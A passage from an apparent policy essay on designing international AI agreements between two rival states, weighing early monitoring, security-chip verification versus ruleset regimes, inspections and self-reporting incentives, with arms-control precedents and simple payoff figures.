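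The theory applies much better inside A, which has regulators and courts. A's government could promise a lower fine to a company that reported its own crossing late. This would help if the company was hiding the crossing from the government, but not if the government had told it to keep quiet.

### Starting the monitoring early

B could more easily recognise a crossing if it knew what A's research looked like beforehand. If inspectors first arrive when A's company is using 35 percent of its chips to run AI for its own research, they can't tell whether that is normal. If they had seen the share rise from 10 to 35 percent in six months, they would know what to ask about.

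The 1936 naval treaty required each party, from the start, to send the others its building programme every year and the details of each ship at least four months before construction began. The later START treaties on nuclear weapons went further by including inspections. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), START I inspectors kept a 24-hour presence at certain facilities and checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. New START relied instead on periodic inspections and data exchanges.

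That monitoring ended over a dispute that had little to do with the weapons it covered. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could properly check the other any longer. A could similarly end B's access during an unrelated quarrel, perhaps just before A reaches the milestone.

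The baseline would also keep changing. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one group of tasks between March and October 2026, so a large change in six months may be normal. A could also exaggerate its automation at the start to make later growth look smaller. Early monitoring would still give B something to compare A's reports with, and A's staff would have to keep any lies consistent for longer. But the monitoring would also expose more of A's secrets, and over a longer period.

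### Reducing what the first cheat can gain

Aarne and Petrie ask which kind of agreement gives the smallest advantage to the first country that cheats. They compare two that rely on the security chips described earlier. In a verification agreement, the chips let each country prove how it has used them. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and a country cannot change the rules without the approval of all or most of the others.

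Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable than the ruleset. If A secretly found a way around the ruleset, B's chips would still be restricted, and B might need a long time to unlock them. Under a verification agreement, B could respond as soon as it found out. They make an exception for a situation in which a country could win within hours of cheating, which they do not currently find plausible. The ruleset does have the advantage that no country can suddenly abandon it. Aarne and Petrie admit that a verification agreement could collapse suddenly, because each country would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips.

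In their model's earlier example, winning is worth 1.5, cooperating is worth 1, and the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. If the cheat's chance of winning is 60 percent under a verification agreement, cheating is worth 0.81, which is less than cooperating. If that chance rises to 80 percent under a ruleset, cheating is worth 1.08, which is more.

A triggered agreement already limits A's advantage to some extent, because B keeps developing at full speed until someone declares a crossing. The danger is greater if B crosses first, reports it and slows down while A secretly carries on. B would then need the right to speed up again immediately, because the three-month wait in the escalator clause would use up a quarter of a twelve-month lead window.

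Chips could also enforce the reversed burden of proof. Aarne and Petrie discuss rules that expire unless the approving countries renew them, after which the chips would allow only a basic set of uses. If A failed to show that it had not reached the milestone, B could refuse to renew, and A's research would stop without anyone having to declare that A had reached it. But B could also refuse to renew to extract concessions. Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and they say that even the basic rules would be hard to enforce with an early version of the chips.

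### Which design would work best for A and B?

The table assumes that A is ahead and likely to cross first. Its entries are judgements, since nobody has tried these designs on AI.

| Design | Does hiding still pay? | Cost of a false alarm | Would A sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A must show it has not crossed | Only if A can forge the evidence | High, since both slow down | Only if the proof is easy to give |
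| Any party can start the obligations | Less, if B dares to accuse | High, and B may cause one deliberately | Probably not |
| Fixed date | No, but A may cross before the date | High if the date is too early | More likely if the date is distant |
| Computing threshold | Only if A can hide chips or use fewer | High if growth has another cause | Perhaps, if the threshold is above its current plans |
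| Inspections on demand | Yes, unless B uses them | A few days' disruption | Perhaps, with limits on access |
| Leniency for self-reporting | Yes, unless detection is already good | None | Probably |
| Monitoring from signature | Less than without it | Low if it leads only to questions | Perhaps, if it reveals few secrets |

The designs that do most to prevent hiding also tend to make mistakes more harmful, so it would make sense to combine them. B could monitor A from the time the treaty is signed and have a yearly quota of inspections. If A failed to satisfy B in one quarter, an inspection would follow, and the slowdown would begin only if the inspectors were not satisfied or A refused to let them in.

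This would help an honest A considerably. Suppose A again has a 5 percent chance of failing each quarter, but an inspection then clears it 90 percent of the time. The chance of a needless slowdown falls to 0.5 percent a quarter, or about 6 percent over three years instead of 46 percent. If A were guilty, it would have to deceive both the monitors and the inspectors, or refuse access, which would also trigger the obligations. However, inspections would take time, and a very short lead window might close before they finished.

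Whether A would sign depends on how much it expects to gain from its lead. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would refuse if the risk of catastrophe were 10 percent, because racing would be worth 1.08 to it and cooperating only 1. At a 20 percent risk, it would sign, because racing would be worth 0.96. These figures leave out the cost of monitoring, which could easily be larger than the 0.04 it would gain by signing.

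If A refused to sign, B could still use part of the 1936 approach. The escalator clause did not need Japan's signature, because the other powers had only agreed among themselves what they could do if Japan broke the limits. B and its allies could agree to slow down for as long as A gave them convincing evidence that it had not reached the milestone, and to speed up if A stopped providing it. If A wanted B to slow down, it would then have a reason to provide the evidence. But the agreement would not slow A, and if A stopped cooperating, the race would get faster.
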